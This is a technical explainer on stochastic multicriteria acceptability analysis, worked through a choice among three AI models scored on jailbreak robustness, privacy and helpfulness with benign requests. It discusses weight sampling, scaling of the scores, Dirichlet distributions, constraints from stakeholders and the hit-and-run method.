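The line where A and B tie separates the jailbreak corner from the other two. It meets the edge where *r* is zero at *j* = 0.2084 and the edge where *p* is zero at *j* = 0.2044. A beats B on the jailbreak side of the line, which covers 0.7916 of the first edge and 0.7956 of the second. The product of these fractions is 0.630, so A beats B in 63.0% of the weight space. The line is almost parallel to the edge where *j* is zero because B's leads over A on privacy and benign requests are nearly the same, at 12.4 and 12.1 points. A therefore beats B when jailbreak robustness gets more than about a fifth of the weight, almost regardless of how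 the rest is divided between the other two criteria.

The line between A and C cuts off the benign-request corner, including 0.4029 of one edge and 0.3758 of the other. C beats A in that piece, which is 15.1% of the space, and A beats C in the other 84.9%. The third line, between C and B, cuts off the jailbreak corner again, including 0.6413 of one edge and 0.8565 of the other. C beats B in that piece, which is 54.9% of the space.

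All three lines cross where *j* is 0.205, *p* is 0.184 and *r* is 0.610, and at that point the three models have the same weighted sum. C comes first in a triangle with this point as its tip. The triangle's base lies on the edge where privacy has no weight, between *j* = 0.1435 and *j* = 0.4029. The base covers 0.2594 of the edge, and the tip is 0.1843 of the way from that edge to the privacy corner, so C's share of first places is 0.2594 × 0.1843, or 4.8%.

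A ranks first wherever it beats B, except inside C's small triangle. The part of that triangle where A beats B covers 3.7% of the weight space, which leaves A with 59.3%. B ranks first in the 35.9% that remains outside A's area and C's triangle.

The same lines divide the weight space into six pieces, one for each possible order of the three models:

| Order | Share of the weight space |
|---|---|
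| A, C, B | 50.1% |
| B, A, C | 25.5% |
| B, C, A | 10.4% |
| A, B, C | 9.2% |
| C, A, B | 3.7% |
| C, B, A | 1.1% |

A model's acceptability for a given rank is the sum of the pieces in which it takes that rank. For example, A is second in the orders B, A, C and C, A, B, so its second-place acceptability is 29.2%. A model's central weights are the centre of gravity of its first-place region. For C, this is the average of the three corners of its small triangle.

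| Model | First | Second | Third | Central weights *j*, *p*, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.3% | 29.2% | 11.5% | 0.48, 0.28, 0.24 |
| B | 35.9% | 10.3% | 53.8% | 0.10, 0.46, 0.44 |
| C | 4.8% | 60.5% | 34.7% | 0.25, 0.06, 0.69 |

A ranks first or second in 88.5% of the weight space. Its average supporter gives nearly half the weight to jailbreak robustness and splits the rest fairly evenly among the other criteria.

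B tends to rank first or last, and ranks second in only about a tenth of the weight space. It has the best scores on privacy and on helpfulness with benign requests, but its jailbreak score is far below those of the other two models, so it ranks last when that criterion gets much weight and first when it gets little. B's central weights are about equal for privacy and helpfulness, but they are only an average. The region where B ranks first extends along the whole edge between the privacy and helpfulness corners, so B is also the top choice for someone who cares about only one of those two criteria.

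C is usually second. It ranks first only in a small region, where stakeholders give between 60% and 86% of the weight to benign requests, between 14% and 40% to jailbreak robustness, and at most about 18% to privacy. The service manager's weights of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 fall within these ranges and are close to C's central weights. Someone who cared only about benign requests would choose B. C's supporters also care about jailbreaks, enough to rule out B but not enough to prefer A. Even for them, C leads the runner-up by at most 2.8 points, whereas A's lead reaches 8.9 and B's reaches 12.4.

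### Why SMAA-2 counts every rank

The 1998 version of SMAA would have reported only first places and central weights. On those measures, B looks like the only serious rival to A, and C looks negligible. Lahdelma and Salminen call that version "elitistic" because it may give large shares only to extreme options that lack sufficient majority support. B comes close to that description. It has more than seven times as many first places as C, but it loses to C in 54.9% of the weight space and ranks last in more than half.

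In a group that disagrees, second and third places matter because the final choice will probably not be everyone's favourite. The full table shows how low each model is likely to rank for people who prefer another. If the organisation cannot have A, perhaps because the provider withdraws it, the choice between B and C depends on whether it wants more first places or fewer last places. The indices alone do not determine which is better. Methods exist for reducing them to a single ranking, but each requires a judgement about how much a second place is worth compared with a first.

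Pairwise winning shares add information that the full table of ranks lacks, because a model's share against a given rival, unlike its first-rank acceptability, does not depend on which other candidates are present. Suppose the organisation sets a minimum standard of 60 for jailbreak robustness, which excludes B. C's first-rank acceptability then rises from 4.8% to 15.1%, although C itself has not changed, and A's rises to 84.9%. These figures are the pairwise shares of A and C against each other. If C were excluded instead, A would have 63.0% and B 37.0%.

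A dominated model shows the opposite pattern. If Gemini 2.5 Flash, which B dominates on these three criteria, were added as a fourth candidate, it would never rank first, and its pairwise share against B would be zero. It would rank last in 95.9% of the weight space but second in 1.1%, where almost all the weight is on benign requests. A few second places therefore do not show that a model belongs on the shortlist.

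### What a first-rank acceptability of 59% means

The usual terms for rank acceptability make it easy to misread A's 59.3% as a 59.3% chance that A is the right choice. Pelegrina and Pelissari call rank acceptability the probability that an option takes a certain position, and van Valkenhoef's manual labels the output "rank probabilities".

Calling the 59.3% a probability is correct in the sense that a weight vector drawn at random from the whole triangle has that chance of putting A first. The figure would also be a sensible forecast about a particular person if the analyst knew nothing of that person's priorities and considered all weight vectors equally plausible. But people seldom believe that all weight vectors are equally plausible. In three-quarters of evenly drawn weight vectors, a single criterion carries more than half the total weight, and few people who run an enquiry service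 would expect their colleagues' priorities to be that lopsided so often.

The percentage therefore depends on the analyst's assumption about how the weights are distributed. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023), which also uses a weighted sum and fixed scores, treats this distribution as an input needed to calculate the indices. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, compares the sampled weight vectors to a panel whose members each vote for a model. In this comparison, A receives 59.3% of the votes, but the panel is hypothetical. If the real organisation had 100 staff, of whom 90 shared the data protection officer's weights and 10 shared the service manager's, B would be the first choice of 90 people, C of 10, and A of none. A's acceptability would still be 59.3%, because the calculation uses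 no information about the staff.

There may also be no single right choice, in which case the figure can't be the probability that a model is the right one. Once a person's weights are known, their ranking involves no chance. B comes first for the data protection officer and C for the service manager. Whose weights should count is still an open question, and the size of a region in the triangle doesn't help answer it.

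For the same reason, a small share is not enough to reject a model. Tervonen suggests treating an option as inefficient when its first-rank acceptability is close to zero, and gives "below 0.05" as an example. At 4.8%, C would narrowly count as inefficient by that threshold, although it is the service manager's first choice and ranks second in most of the weight space.

The boundaries between the regions are more dependable than the percentages because they depend only on the scores, not on how the analyst samples the weights. A can come first only if jailbreak robustness has a weight above 0.205, and B only if it has a weight below 0.208. An organisation that can agree whether this weight should be above or below about a fifth can therefore, without agreeing on anything else, eliminate one of the two.

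## Putting safety scores on a common scale

Model A's first-rank acceptability of 59.3% depends on leaving every score as a percentage. A weight is the value of one unit on a criterion, so it has no meaning until the analyst chooses the unit. If the analyst had recorded every model's privacy score as a proportion, such as 0.787 instead of 78.7 for A, privacy would have had a hundredth of its influence at the same weights.

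Scoring two criteria over the same range does not make a point on one worth as much as a point on the other. The UK government's guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, warns that a unit on one scale does not necessarily equal a unit on another. It also rejects weights that reflect importance alone. Safety matters a great deal to someone buying a family car, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, safety should get little weight in the choice between them.

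Moving a scale's zero point does not change how a weighted sum ranks the models. Adding ten points to every model's privacy score, for example, raises every total by the same amount. Stretching the scale can change the ranking, because it widens the gaps between models on that criterion.

### Min-max scaling changes the leader

Hocine (2026), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness*, describes the usual practice of converting unlike criteria to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them up. A common way to do this is min-max scaling, which gives the worst candidate 0 and the best 1:

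scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

| Model | Jailbreak robustness | Privacy | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.82 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Original points between 0 and 1 | 47.1 | 21.7 | 12.1 |

Sampling the weights evenly, exactly as before, now gives a different leader:

| Model | First, original scale | First, min-max | Last, original scale | Last, min-max |
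|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.3% | 27.6% | 11.5% | 33.3% |
| B | 35.9% | 66.2% | 53.8% | 25.3% |
| C | 4.8% | 6.3% | 34.7% | 41.3% |

Min-max scaling makes A's 47.1-point lead over B on jailbreak robustness the same size as B's 12.1-point lead over A on benign requests. With equal weights, one original point on benign requests therefore counts as much as 3.9 points on jailbreak robustness. Equal weights on the min-max scale are the same as original-scale weights of 0.14 for jailbreak robustness, 0.31 for the remaining criterion and 0.55 for benign requests. These weights favour B, although no test scores or opinions have changed.

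Min-max scaling also doesn't change the trade-offs at which A overtakes B, measured in original points. But A beats B for 63.0% of evenly drawn weights on the original scale and only 31.8% on the min-max scale.

Stated weights are just as easy to misread. The service manager's weights of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 put C first on the original scale. On the min-max scale, the same weights put B first with 0.70, ahead of C with 0.55 and A with 0.32. To keep the manager's priorities, the analyst has to multiply each weight by its criterion's range on the original scale, then divide by the sum of the products. The resulting weights of 0.61, 0.05 and 0.34 put C first again.

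Sampling weights therefore does not make an analysis neutral. Sampling them evenly gives one full unit of each criterion the same value on average, so whoever chooses the units is also judging how much each criterion matters. Converting the criteria to a different scale makes the same draws uneven.

Min-max scaling sometimes gives a plainly wrong result. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and is choosing between cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Min-max scaling stretches the $200 difference over the whole price scale, so the cheapest car wins even though it is no better than either alternative on any other criterion.

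In principle, the buyer should put less weight on price when the prices are close. People adjust in this way, but not enough. On an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, two of the studies that Monat reviews found averages of 0.34. Sampling the weights evenly would score 0, because the computer draws them from the same distribution however narrow the range of prices is.

### Fixed reference points

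The alternative is to choose the endpoints of each scale without reference to the candidates. For example, the enquiry service might scale jailbreak robustness and privacy from 50 to 100, and benign requests from 70 to 100. These endpoints are invented but plausible. Sampling the weights evenly then puts A first in 49.8% of draws, B in 42.6% and C in 7.6%. If the lower endpoint for benign requests rises from 70 to 80, B comes first in 49.0% of draws and A in 41.3%.

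Fixed endpoints are therefore no more neutral than min-max scaling, but they have the advantage of staying the same when the shortlist changes. Under min-max scaling, dropping C shrinks the privacy range from 21.7 points to 12.4 and lowers A's pairwise winning share against B from 31.8% to 25.0%. A pairwise share is independent of the other candidates only if the scale is too, so under min-max scaling someone could change the share between two models by adding a weak candidate.

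The original percentages are also a fixed scale, from total failure to total success, but the scores of real candidates may cover only a small part of it. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores in aiXamine, jailbreak robustness spans 52.1 points, while robustness to unusual writing styles and typing errors spans 9.2. With equal weights, jailbreak robustness can therefore change a model's total by more than five times as much. This larger effect is reasonable only if a point is worth about the same on both criteria.

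### From scores to harm

A straight-line scale gives every additional point on a criterion the same value. A value function converts each score into a measure of how good it is, so equal gains in score can differ in value. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes building one by fixing the two endpoints, asking people which score lies halfway between them in value, and then splitting each half in the same way. In its example of a call-handling system, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

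Safety may work the other way round. Improving from 98% to 99% safe halves a model's failures, while improving from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%. Whether the first improvement is worth more depends on how harm occurs. If 1,000 attackers each try once, both improvements prevent ten successful attacks, so a linear scale is correct.

If a persistent attacker makes 20 independent attempts, a model that resists a share *s* of attempts resists all 20 with probability *s*²⁰. Increasing *s* from 98% to 99% raises that probability from 67% to 82%, but increasing it from 50% to 51% leaves the probability close to zero. On this measure A scores 73.9, C scores 12.7 and B scores close to zero. If these scores replace the jailbreak percentages and the other two criteria keep their original scales, A comes first in 73.6% of draws and B in 26.4%. C never comes first, because it now trails A by 61.2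 points on jailbreak robustness instead of 8.3.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has resisted nineteen versions of a trick will probably resist the twentieth. The true curve is therefore less steep. Still, an organisation can look for evidence on how often attackers try again, and that is a better basis for choosing a curve than the spread of scores on its shortlist.

The benchmarking consortium MLCommons also grades by proportional differences in failures. In its AILuminate safety benchmark, a system is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as a reference system, and "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many. The reference combines results from two of the best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It reflects the state of the art at the time MLCommons chose it, so the same grade may mean something different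 against a later reference.

### Unlike measures in aiXamine

Most aiXamine tests report the percentage of acceptable answers, but two use other statistics. One fairness test uses Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two categories are associated, such as a person's sex and the salary level a model predicts. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and Deniz and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. They chose Cramér's V over the chi-squared statistic because the latter depends on the sample size.

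The other exception is the privacy test that compares a model's judgements with people's. Its result is a correlation between −1 and 1, which the researchers convert to a range of 0 to 1. A model whose judgements had no relation to people's would therefore score 50 out of 100, whereas a model that leaked every email address would score 0 on the leak test. Scoring any correlation of zero or below as 0 would lower the overall privacy scores of A, B and C by 3.6, 4.3 and 4.6 points. The gaps between them would change by about a point, so the choice of conversion matters little here.

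Deniz and colleagues argue that Cramér's V can be read on the same scale as accuracy. The two measures have the same range, but an equal score does not necessarily mean equal harm. A fairness score of 90 means an association of 0.1, and nothing about the statistic shows that this is as harmful as complying with one harmful request in ten. Counting answers as either safe or unsafe also loses information, as the researchers acknowledge. A mildly improper reply and detailed instructions for violence each count as one failure, and rescaling the scores later cannot separate them.

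### Sampling the scale as well as the weights

If nobody can settle on a scale, an analyst can sample possible scales as well as weights. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (Angilella, Corrente and Greco, 2018) does this with the Choquet integral, which is more general than a weighted sum because it lets criteria interact. For a sports car buyer, top speed and acceleration are partly redundant, since fast cars usually accelerate well, while a high top speed and a low price together are worth more than the sum of their separate values.

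In the version that allows only pairs to interact, a model's score is

Σ *m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + Σ *m*ᵢⱼ min(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

The first sum covers single criteria and the second covers pairs. All the coefficients *m* add up to 1. A positive pair coefficient raises the score of a model that does well on both criteria, and a negative one reduces double counting.

Suppose the organisation gives weights of 0.2 to jailbreak robustness, 0.2 to privacy, 0.3 to benign requests and 0.3 to the lower of a model's jailbreak and privacy scores. A then scores 83.7, C 79.1 and B 72.2. An ordinary weighted sum would instead split the last 0.3 equally between jailbreak robustness and privacy. Using the lower score reduces B's total by 6.0 points relative to that sum, but A's and C's by only about 3 each, because B's jailbreak and privacy scores are furthest apart. Like a minimum standard, this method penalises a model for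 being weak on one of the two criteria, but it doesn't rule the model out.

*Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral* (2017) names two main drawbacks of the Choquet integral. The first is the number of coefficients, which for nine criteria is 510 if every combination can interact and 45 if only pairs can. The second is that all the criteria must share a scale. In a weighted sum, the analyst can offset a change of unit by changing the weight. But the Choquet integral depends on whether an AI model's privacy score is higher or lower than its jailbreak score, and if those scores aren't comparable, changing the weights doesn't fix the problem. Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, notes that research on learning the Choquet integral from data has mostly been confined to the coefficients.

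Angilella and colleagues build the scale from random numbers. For each criterion, they draw one number between 0 and 1 for each distinct score, sort the numbers, and assign them in order, with the lowest going to the worst score. They then draw coefficients that agree with any preferences the decision-maker has stated, and repeat the procedure many times.

In their example with ten cars, a Seat came first in 71.8% of the draws and a Skoda in 28.1%. They then fixed the scale that fitted the buyer's stated preferences by the widest margin and sampled only the coefficients. The Seat's share rose to 97.1% and the Skoda's fell to zero, so an analyst using only that scale would have greatly overstated the Seat's lead. The example gives the slowest car the highest value for acceleration, which makes it unreliable as a guide to cars and shows why analysts need to check the direction of every scale.

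Random scales discard too much information about safety scores. They would show that A beats B on jailbreak robustness, but not that the margin is 47.1 points. Sampling from a few defensible sets of endpoints or value functions would keep that information. Interactions between criteria may also be avoidable. The Government Analysis Function treats the answer "it depends" as a sign that a weighted sum may not fit, and says that revising the criteria is usually simpler than adopting another formula.

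### Choosing the endpoints in advance

An organisation should fix its endpoints before it sees the scores and give a reason for each. The minimum standard is a natural lower endpoint, and the best performance the organisation could realistically hope for is a natural upper one. Each weight then represents the value of going from barely acceptable to as good as can be expected, which people can discuss. A later candidate that scores above the upper endpoint can receive more than 100, so the scale need not change.

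Monat tested fixed endpoints with 42 students and staff, who chose between three cars with nearly equal prices. The worst car ranked above the second best for six people under min-max scaling, even with questions about how much each range mattered, and for nobody under fixed endpoints. Monat designed the task to expose the weakness of min-max scaling, and the methods hardly differed on the winner: the same car came first for all 42 people under one and for 41 under the other. Asking stakeholders about ranges can correct most of the distortion, but analysts using SMAA can't make that correction when they sample weights because nobody has stated any. Fixed endpoints are therefore more important for SMAA than for ordinary weighting.

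The drawback is that someone has to choose the endpoints, and people choose very different ones. Monat's participants gave figures from $22,000 to $60,000 as a very poor price for an ordinary family car. Endpoints that are too far apart make real candidates look almost identical. Endpoints also go out of date, and revising them changes what every earlier weight meant, so the organisation would have to convert those weights or collect them again.

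## Choosing which weights to sample

A fixed scale defines what a point on each criterion means, but the analyst still has to choose a probability distribution for the weights. Other distributions can look just as neutral as the even one, under which A took 59.3% of first places, and give quite different results. All the calculations below keep the scores on their original 0 to 100 scales.

### The Dirichlet distribution and its parameters

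The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter, α, for each criterion. Its density at a weight vector is proportional to

*w*₁^(α₁ − 1) × *w*₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × *w*ₙ^(αₙ − 1)

When every α is 1, all the exponents are zero, so the density is constant and the distribution is the even one. To sample from any other Dirichlet distribution, a computer draws one number per criterion from a gamma distribution with that criterion's α as its shape, then divides each number by their total. The gamma distribution with α = 1 is the exponential distribution, so this method extends the earlier one by letting α vary.

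The ratios between the parameters determine the average weights, and their total determines how widely the draws spread. If α₀ is the total, criterion *i* has an average weight of αᵢ/α₀. The standard deviation of a weight with average *m* is

√(*m*(1 − *m*)/(α₀ + 1))

For example, parameters of 3, 12 and 5 give the data protection officer's weights of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for privacy. With these parameters, B comes first in 79% of draws and A in 21%. Multiplying all three parameters by five keeps the averages the same and reduces the standard deviation for privacy to 0.05.

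Saint-Hilary and Cadour, in *A simple way to unify multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) and stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, use this property to compare the benefits and risks of medicines. They treat the distribution's precision as the decision-makers' confidence in their stated preferences. With complete confidence, every draw gives the same weights, and with none, the analysis is ordinary SMAA. *Using multi-criteria decision analysis to describe stakeholder preferences*, a study of prescribing in England, also used a Dirichlet distribution for stakeholders' weights. The study ran 1,000 simulations with uncertain scores, uncertain weights, and both.

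An analyst who knows nothing about the priorities will probably give every criterion the same parameter. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) explains that values above 1 push the draws towards the centre of the weight space, while values below 1 push them towards the edges and corners. In the running example, this changes the first-rank acceptabilities as follows:

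| All three parameters | Priorities that the draws represent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Each person cares about a single criterion | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Mostly lopsided | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| 1 | Every weight vector equally likely | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| 2 | Fairly balanced | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | Close to equal | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Very large | Exactly equal | 100% | 0% | 0% |

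Every row gives each criterion an average weight of one third, so wanting to treat the criteria equally doesn't determine which row to use. The rows represent different assumptions about how strongly each person favors a single criterion. Steinle, who applied the method to language models, also warns that the parameters determine which model it recommends.

### What even sampling assumes about people

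Sampling weights uniformly makes a strong assumption about how likely a stakeholder is to put more than half the weight on one criterion, and that probability falls as criteria are added. The weight vectors that put more than half the weight on a particular criterion form a copy of the weight space in one corner, with sides half as long. With *n* criteria, the space has *n* − 1 dimensions, so each copy takes up (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ of it. The copies don't overlap, because only one criterion can have more than half the weight, so the probability that some criterion does is *n*/2ⁿ⁻¹.

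| Number of criteria | Some criterion has more than half the weight | Privacy has at least 0.60 | Average size of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 16% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 19% | 1.0% | 0.41 |
| 9 | 3.5% | 0.07% | 0.31 |

Most simulated people have one dominant concern when there are three criteria, but very few do when there are nine. Of 10,000 draws over the nine aiXamine criteria, only about seven would give privacy as much weight as the data protection officer does. As the analyst adds criteria, the results therefore move towards those of a plain average, even though nobody's priorities have changed. A model that is outstanding on one criterion but mediocre on the rest loses most of its first-place rankings.

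An organisation that expects some stakeholders to have an overriding concern can use parameters below 1, or sample the criteria in groups.

### Splitting a criterion, and sampling by group

Double counting is also a problem when sampling weights evenly, because each criterion gets the same average weight. If an analyst splits one of three criteria into two, the two together get an average weight of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

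Suppose the analyst enters privacy as two columns and each model has the same score on both. Sampling the weights evenly then puts B first in 49.9% of draws, A in 49.2% and C in 0.9%. A loses its earlier lead of 23 percentage points, although the second column adds no new information.

People also tend to give a criterion more total weight once someone has split it into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how stated weights change when a questionnaire divides an objective into more detailed parts, and later work calls the effect splitting bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* attributes this bias to people starting from equal weights within each group of criteria and adjusting too little. Sampling weights evenly amounts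 to starting from equal weights and making no adjustment.

Sampling in two stages fixes this. The analyst first draws weights for the broad concerns, then draws shares for the columns within each concern and multiplies each share by the concern's weight. If privacy gets 0.40 in the first stage and its two columns get shares of 0.25 and 0.75 in the second, their weights are 0.10 and 0.30. Privacy's total weight now averages one third however many columns it has, and A's share in the example returns to 59.3%.

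Sampling weights evenly across the characteristics in a published test suite gives more weight to topics that the suite splits into several characteristics. Three of the eight characteristics in DecodingTrust, a suite of trustworthiness tests for language models, concern robustness, so robustness would get 37.5% of the weight on average. In TrustLLM, another such suite, only one of the six scored characteristics concerns robustness, so it would get 17%. Steinle combined and reweighted DecodingTrust's three robustness characteristics before comparing the two suites. TrustLLM also has 31 sub-characteristics, which Steinle combined within their parent characteristics before combining the parents.

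Grouping also restores to the sample some of the people who care mostly about one criterion. If the nine aiXamine criteria formed three groups of three, a single criterion would carry more than half the weight in about 15% of draws, compared with 3.5% without groups. But someone has to choose the groups, and a concern with its own group gets more weight than one that shares a group. The people who choose the criteria should therefore choose the groups at the same time and explain their choice.

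### Using what stakeholders do agree on

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on something less precise. SMAA can use any such statement that can be written as a linear constraint, meaning an equation or inequality where each weight is only multiplied by a fixed number.

| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak robustness counts at least as much as privacy | *j* ≥ *p* |
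| Privacy should have between 10% and 40% of the weight | 0.1 ≤ *p* ≤ 0.4 |
| A point of privacy is worth one to three points of benign requests | *r* ≤ *p* ≤ 3*r* |
| "I would rather have B than A" | 47.1*j* ≤ 12.4*p* + 12.1*r* |

The last statement is a judgement about whole models, which many people find easier to make than one about weights. The others are about the value of a point on each scale, and the analyst has to make that clear when asking stakeholders.

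An ordering of the criteria is often the easiest thing to obtain. Three criteria have six possible orderings, each covering a sixth of the weight space:

| Criteria from most to least weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak robustness, privacy, benign requests | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak robustness, benign requests, privacy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Privacy, jailbreak robustness, benign requests | 74.1% | 25.9% | 0% |
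| Benign requests, jailbreak robustness, privacy | 52.9% | 18.5% | 28.7% |
| Benign requests, privacy, jailbreak robustness | 14.6% | 85.4% | 0% |
| Privacy, benign requests, jailbreak robustness | 14.4% | 85.6% | 0% |

If everyone agrees on the first ordering, the decision is settled, because A wins at every remaining weight vector. These vectors form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A has the highest weighted sum at all three corners, so it also has the highest sum at every mixture of them. A wins everywhere under the second ordering for the same reason.

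The other orderings don't settle the choice, but they show that the next question to ask is whether jailbreak robustness has the lowest weight. If it does, B comes first about 85% of the time. Under each ordering where it doesn't, A comes first most often. C can come first only under the fourth ordering, the service manager's.

More information about preferences doesn't always bring the group closer to a choice. *Package ‘smaa’* (van Valkenhoef, 2024) includes decision entropy, which measures how hard the winner is to predict. It is minus the sum of each first-rank acceptability times its natural logarithm, so it is zero when one model always wins and 1.10 when three models win equally often. Here it is 0.82 with no constraints and 0 under the first ordering, but 1.01 under the service manager's, so the winner is harder to predict with that ordering than with no constraints.

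An older shortcut replaces an ordering with the rank-order centroid, which is the average of all the sets of weights that the ordering allows. *Use of Information Entropy and MACBETH Methods in the Replacement Rates of Multicriteria Methods* notes that this shortcut assumes each of those sets is equally likely to be the true one. For the service manager's ordering, the centroid gives 0.61 to benign requests, 0.28 to jailbreak robustness and 0.11 to privacy. With these weights, C scores 86.5 and A scores 86.4, but sampling from all the sets that the ordering allows puts A first almost twice as often as C.

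Statements can also contradict one another. In *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco recommend checking for this before sampling. The analyst uses a linear programme, a standard optimisation method, to search for weights that satisfy every statement with some margin. If there are none, the analyst finds the smallest sets of statements whose removal would resolve the conflict and lets the decision-maker choose which set to drop.

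### Drawing weights inside the constraints

The simplest way to sample under constraints is to draw from the whole weight space and reject every vector that breaks a constraint. Under a complete ordering of the criteria, this keeps one draw in six with three criteria and one in 362,880 with nine. For a complete ordering, the analyst can instead keep every draw by sorting its weights so that the top criterion gets the largest. But sorting doesn't help with most other constraints. For example, requiring each of nine criteria to have at least 5% of the weight rejects more than 99% of draws.

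Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues (2012), in *Hit-and-run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis*, point out that earlier efficient methods covered only special cases such as complete orderings. Hit-and-run handles any combination of linear inequalities. It moves through the permitted region one step at a time:

1. Start from a weight vector that satisfies every constraint.
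2. Pick a random direction that keeps the total of the weights at 1.
3. Find how far the line through the current vector runs, both ways, before it hits a constraint.
4. Move to a random point on that stretch of line, with every point equally likely.
5. Record the new vector and return to step 2.

In the long run, the recorded vectors cover the region evenly. *Notes on ‘Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation’* (van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and Postmus, 2014) extended the method to equations, so an analyst can combine an exact statement, such as "privacy counts exactly twice as much as benign requests", with vaguer ones.

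Each vector lies near the one before, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent draws, and the earlier formula understates the standard error. According to van Valkenhoef's *hitandrun-package*, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions. Going from three criteria to nine raises the number of dimensions from two to eight, which multiplies the steps needed by about 64. Running the procedure again from a different starting point and comparing the shares is a practical check.

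### Keeping stakeholder groups apart

Constraints work well for what a whole group agrees on. Where stakeholders fall into camps, the analyst should sample around each camp separately and report one set of results per camp. The two people in the example show what pooling would do:

| Weights sampled | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer's ordering | 14.4% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Service manager's ordering | 52.9% | 18.5% | 28.7% |
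| Half the draws from each ordering | 33.6% | 52.0% | 14.3% |
| Every weight vector within the range of their stated weights | 55.8% | 37.1% | 7.1% |

B is one person's clear favourite and the other's least likely winner, but the third row makes it look like a moderately popular choice. Splitting half and half also means deciding that each person counts equally, and a different split would give a different leader.

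The last row pools the two people's exact weights instead of their orderings, sampling each criterion's weight between the lowest and highest values either person gave. A now leads, although it ranks first under neither person's stated weights. The ranges allow combinations that neither person proposed, such as 0.30 on jailbreak robustness with 0.45 on privacy. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, built ranges of this kind for a hospital scheduling problem. They acknowledge that the ranges contain weight vectors nobody reported, which they include as a precaution.

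More elaborate statistics can have the same effect. *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (2022) models a group's weights as draws from one Dirichlet distribution and estimates its centre and how closely the members cluster around it. This suits a group whose members differ only in degree, but if there are two opposed camps, the centre lies between them and may not match anyone's weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, used data from earlier experiments to show that average weights don't describe individuals and tend to drift towards even weights. An organisation that pools its stakeholders' weights may therefore wrongly conclude that most of them weight the criteria fairly evenly.

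Reporting results separately for each group of stakeholders doesn't settle which group should prevail, and people may distort their answers if they expect a formula to decide. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a severity score for AI incidents that uses stakeholders' own weights. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their method of combining these weights may overlook strategic behaviour and differences in power.

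Boresta and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for stakeholders, which would save the time of asking real people. Agents in the roles of intake staff, medical provider and scheduler rated three criteria from 1 to 9. Their first ratings differed sensibly by role. After three rounds of discussion, the differences could disappear or even reverse, whereas simple averaging preserved them. In a second experiment, agents chose between pairs of emergency-department plans, and their choices depended largely on which plan came first in the prompt. The plans' outcomes helped to predict the choice beyond presentation order in only two of six combinations of model and role. The researchers did not compare the agents with real patients or staff, so even the sensible first ratings are not evidence of what stakeholders want.

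### Inferring the distribution from comparisons

A third approach, between assuming a distribution and obtaining exact weights, is to ask a few questions and infer a distribution from the answers. Arcidiacono and colleagues ask the decision-maker to compare pairs of options. They average the weight vectors that fit the answers, and give each sampled vector a probability that falls with its distance from that average. In the version that performed best, a single number controls how fast the probability falls, and the analyst sets it to maximize the total probability of the vectors that agree with all the answers.

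The test of this idea used simulated decision-makers. Each of 1,000 runs generated eight options with random scores on four criteria, none dominated by another, and a hidden weight vector for the simulated person. That person compared four pairs of options, chosen because evenly sampled weights were most divided on them. Each method then predicted the person's preference on the other 24 pairs.

| Method | Correct predictions |
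|---|---|
| Best version of the new method | 85% |
| Earlier method with no central point | 79% |
| Even distribution | 68% |
| Logistic regression | 61% |

In a further set of runs, replacing the centre with equal weights cut the best version's accuracy from 85% to 66%, about the same as the even distribution. Small shifts of the centre made almost no difference. The advantage was smaller on a larger problem with twelve options and six criteria (79% against 71%). Accuracy rose to 90% with nine comparisons but was 87% with nineteen, by which point logistic regression did better.

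The 17-point gap overstates what the method adds, because the even distribution in this test covered the whole weight space and did not use the four answers. A fairer comparison would have sampled evenly from only the weights consistent with those answers.

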